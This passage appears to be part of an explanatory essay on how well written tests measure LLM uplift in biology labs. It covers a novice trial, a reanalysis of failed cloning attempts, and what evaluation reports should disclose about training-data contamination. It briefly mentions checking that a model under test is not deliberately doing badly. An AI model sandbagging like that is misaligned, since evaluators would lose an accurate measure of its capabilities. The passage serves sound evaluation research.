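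A test on published protocols can therefore be more useful for ruling danger out than for ruling it in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives an invented example in which a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, while a higher score is only minor evidence that it has the skill and calls for further testing. This rule works only if the test is easier than the real task and the testers give the model suitable tools and make sure that it isn't refusing or deliberately doing badly.

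### What happened in a laboratory

A written test can mislead even without contamination, because a user still has to turn the answers into working experiments. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes help with knowledge from "real uplift", an improvement in what an unskilled person can do in the laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of how much LLMs help novices in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They chose leading models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA and a test of cloning, the joining of DNA pieces into plasmids. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that represented the work of producing a virus. Of those with models,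 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a useful effect. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

The models gave participants good step-by-step instructions for routine cell culture. 69% of participants with models succeeded at it, against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The models did worse at cloning, where they often chose the wrong DNA and reagents for a particular plasmid. This is what one would expect if the models were better at recall than at planning, since cell culture instructions exist in many copies and the plasmid's design was specific to the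 trial. But cloning also required the models to analyse long DNA sequences, which may have been the main difficulty.

At first, lack of hands-on skill seemed to explain most of the cloning failures. Of the 60 participants with models who requested materials, 56 appeared to have requested the right ones, yet only 12 made the correct plasmids. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, that used the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many had requested several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right:

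| | Participants |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Made the correct plasmids | 12 |

So 31 of the 48 failures began with a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 participants with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%. The rate would have been 21% if all 56 had really had one. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, bad advice was a large part of the problem, and the models' good ProtocolQA scores hadn't revealed it. A written test that asked for a complete cloning plan would have been more informative.

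The benchmark questions were also clearer than the participants' requests because experts had written them in precise technical terms. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did poorly on badly worded prompts, though models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore good evidence against treating a written score as a measure of uplift, but we can learn little from it about how much current models would help.

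### What a score can support

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that people should interpret safety evaluations as carefully as any other experiment. Batalis compares them to a laboratory test that finds less of a protein in treated cells. The cells may be making less of the protein or breaking it down faster, but the test measures only the amount, so researchers need another experiment to learn which explanation is right.

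A correct answer could come from either recall or planning, so it doesn't show which one the model used. Batalis's own example concerns a further step in the inference. Finding errors that someone added to a published protocol is not direct evidence that a model can help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment. The cause of the failure in the test is in the text, but in a laboratory the protocol may be correct and the cause may be an old enzyme or a tube that someone shook too hard. The model then has to ask what the user did and suggest a way to tell the possible causes apart.

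To claim that a model can plan hazardous work, a developer would need evidence that the model didn't recall the answers, that its skill with harmless protocols carries over to hazardous ones, and that users can act on its advice. A ProtocolQA score doesn't establish any of these. Batalis doesn't conclude that such tests are bad, though. A sound test can still fail to support a broader claim, and knowing its limits helps researchers choose the next test.

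### What a test report should disclose about its sources

McCaslin and colleagues developed 28 reporting criteria in consultation with 23 experts. Under these criteria, a report should include an example question, the number of questions, how people scored, and which results would count for or against a dangerous capability. But their summary checklist doesn't cover whether the test material was already public, so a developer could complete it without revealing that the model had been trained on all the source protocols.

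OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends limiting contamination by using private or new tasks where possible, and checking whether a model reproduces details of a task before solving it. It also asks for an account of how confirmed cases affected the scores. However, it defines contamination as exposure to the tasks, their answers or close variants. An altered protocol could count as a close variant of its source, but when a question states only a goal, a developer might reasonably decide that the definition excludes the published protocol behind it.

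For a protocol test, readers would need to know:

- how many source protocols were online before the model's training cutoff, and where;
- what the developer found when it searched the training data for those protocols and near copies of them;
- whether the developer filtered out hazardous texts but left the stand-in protocols in;
- whether the model could search the web, which sites the tester blocked, and how often the model opened a source;
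- the model's and experts' scores on published and unpublished protocols separately, with refusals listed apart from wrong answers;
- which scores would have changed the developer's decision, and whether it set them before the test.

For example, a report might state that 40 of a test's 60 plasmid and PCR protocols were online before the cutoff, and that the developer found 35 of them in the training data. It might also state that the model scored 78% on those 35 and 51% on the other 25. If the report also gave the experts' scores on the same two groups, a reader could judge how much of the 27-point gap came from a difference in difficulty.

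Most of this information is safe to publish when the protocols are routine. But a detailed account of a filter or a hazardous test could help someone get around the safeguards. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave the sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. The report would include a statement from that body.
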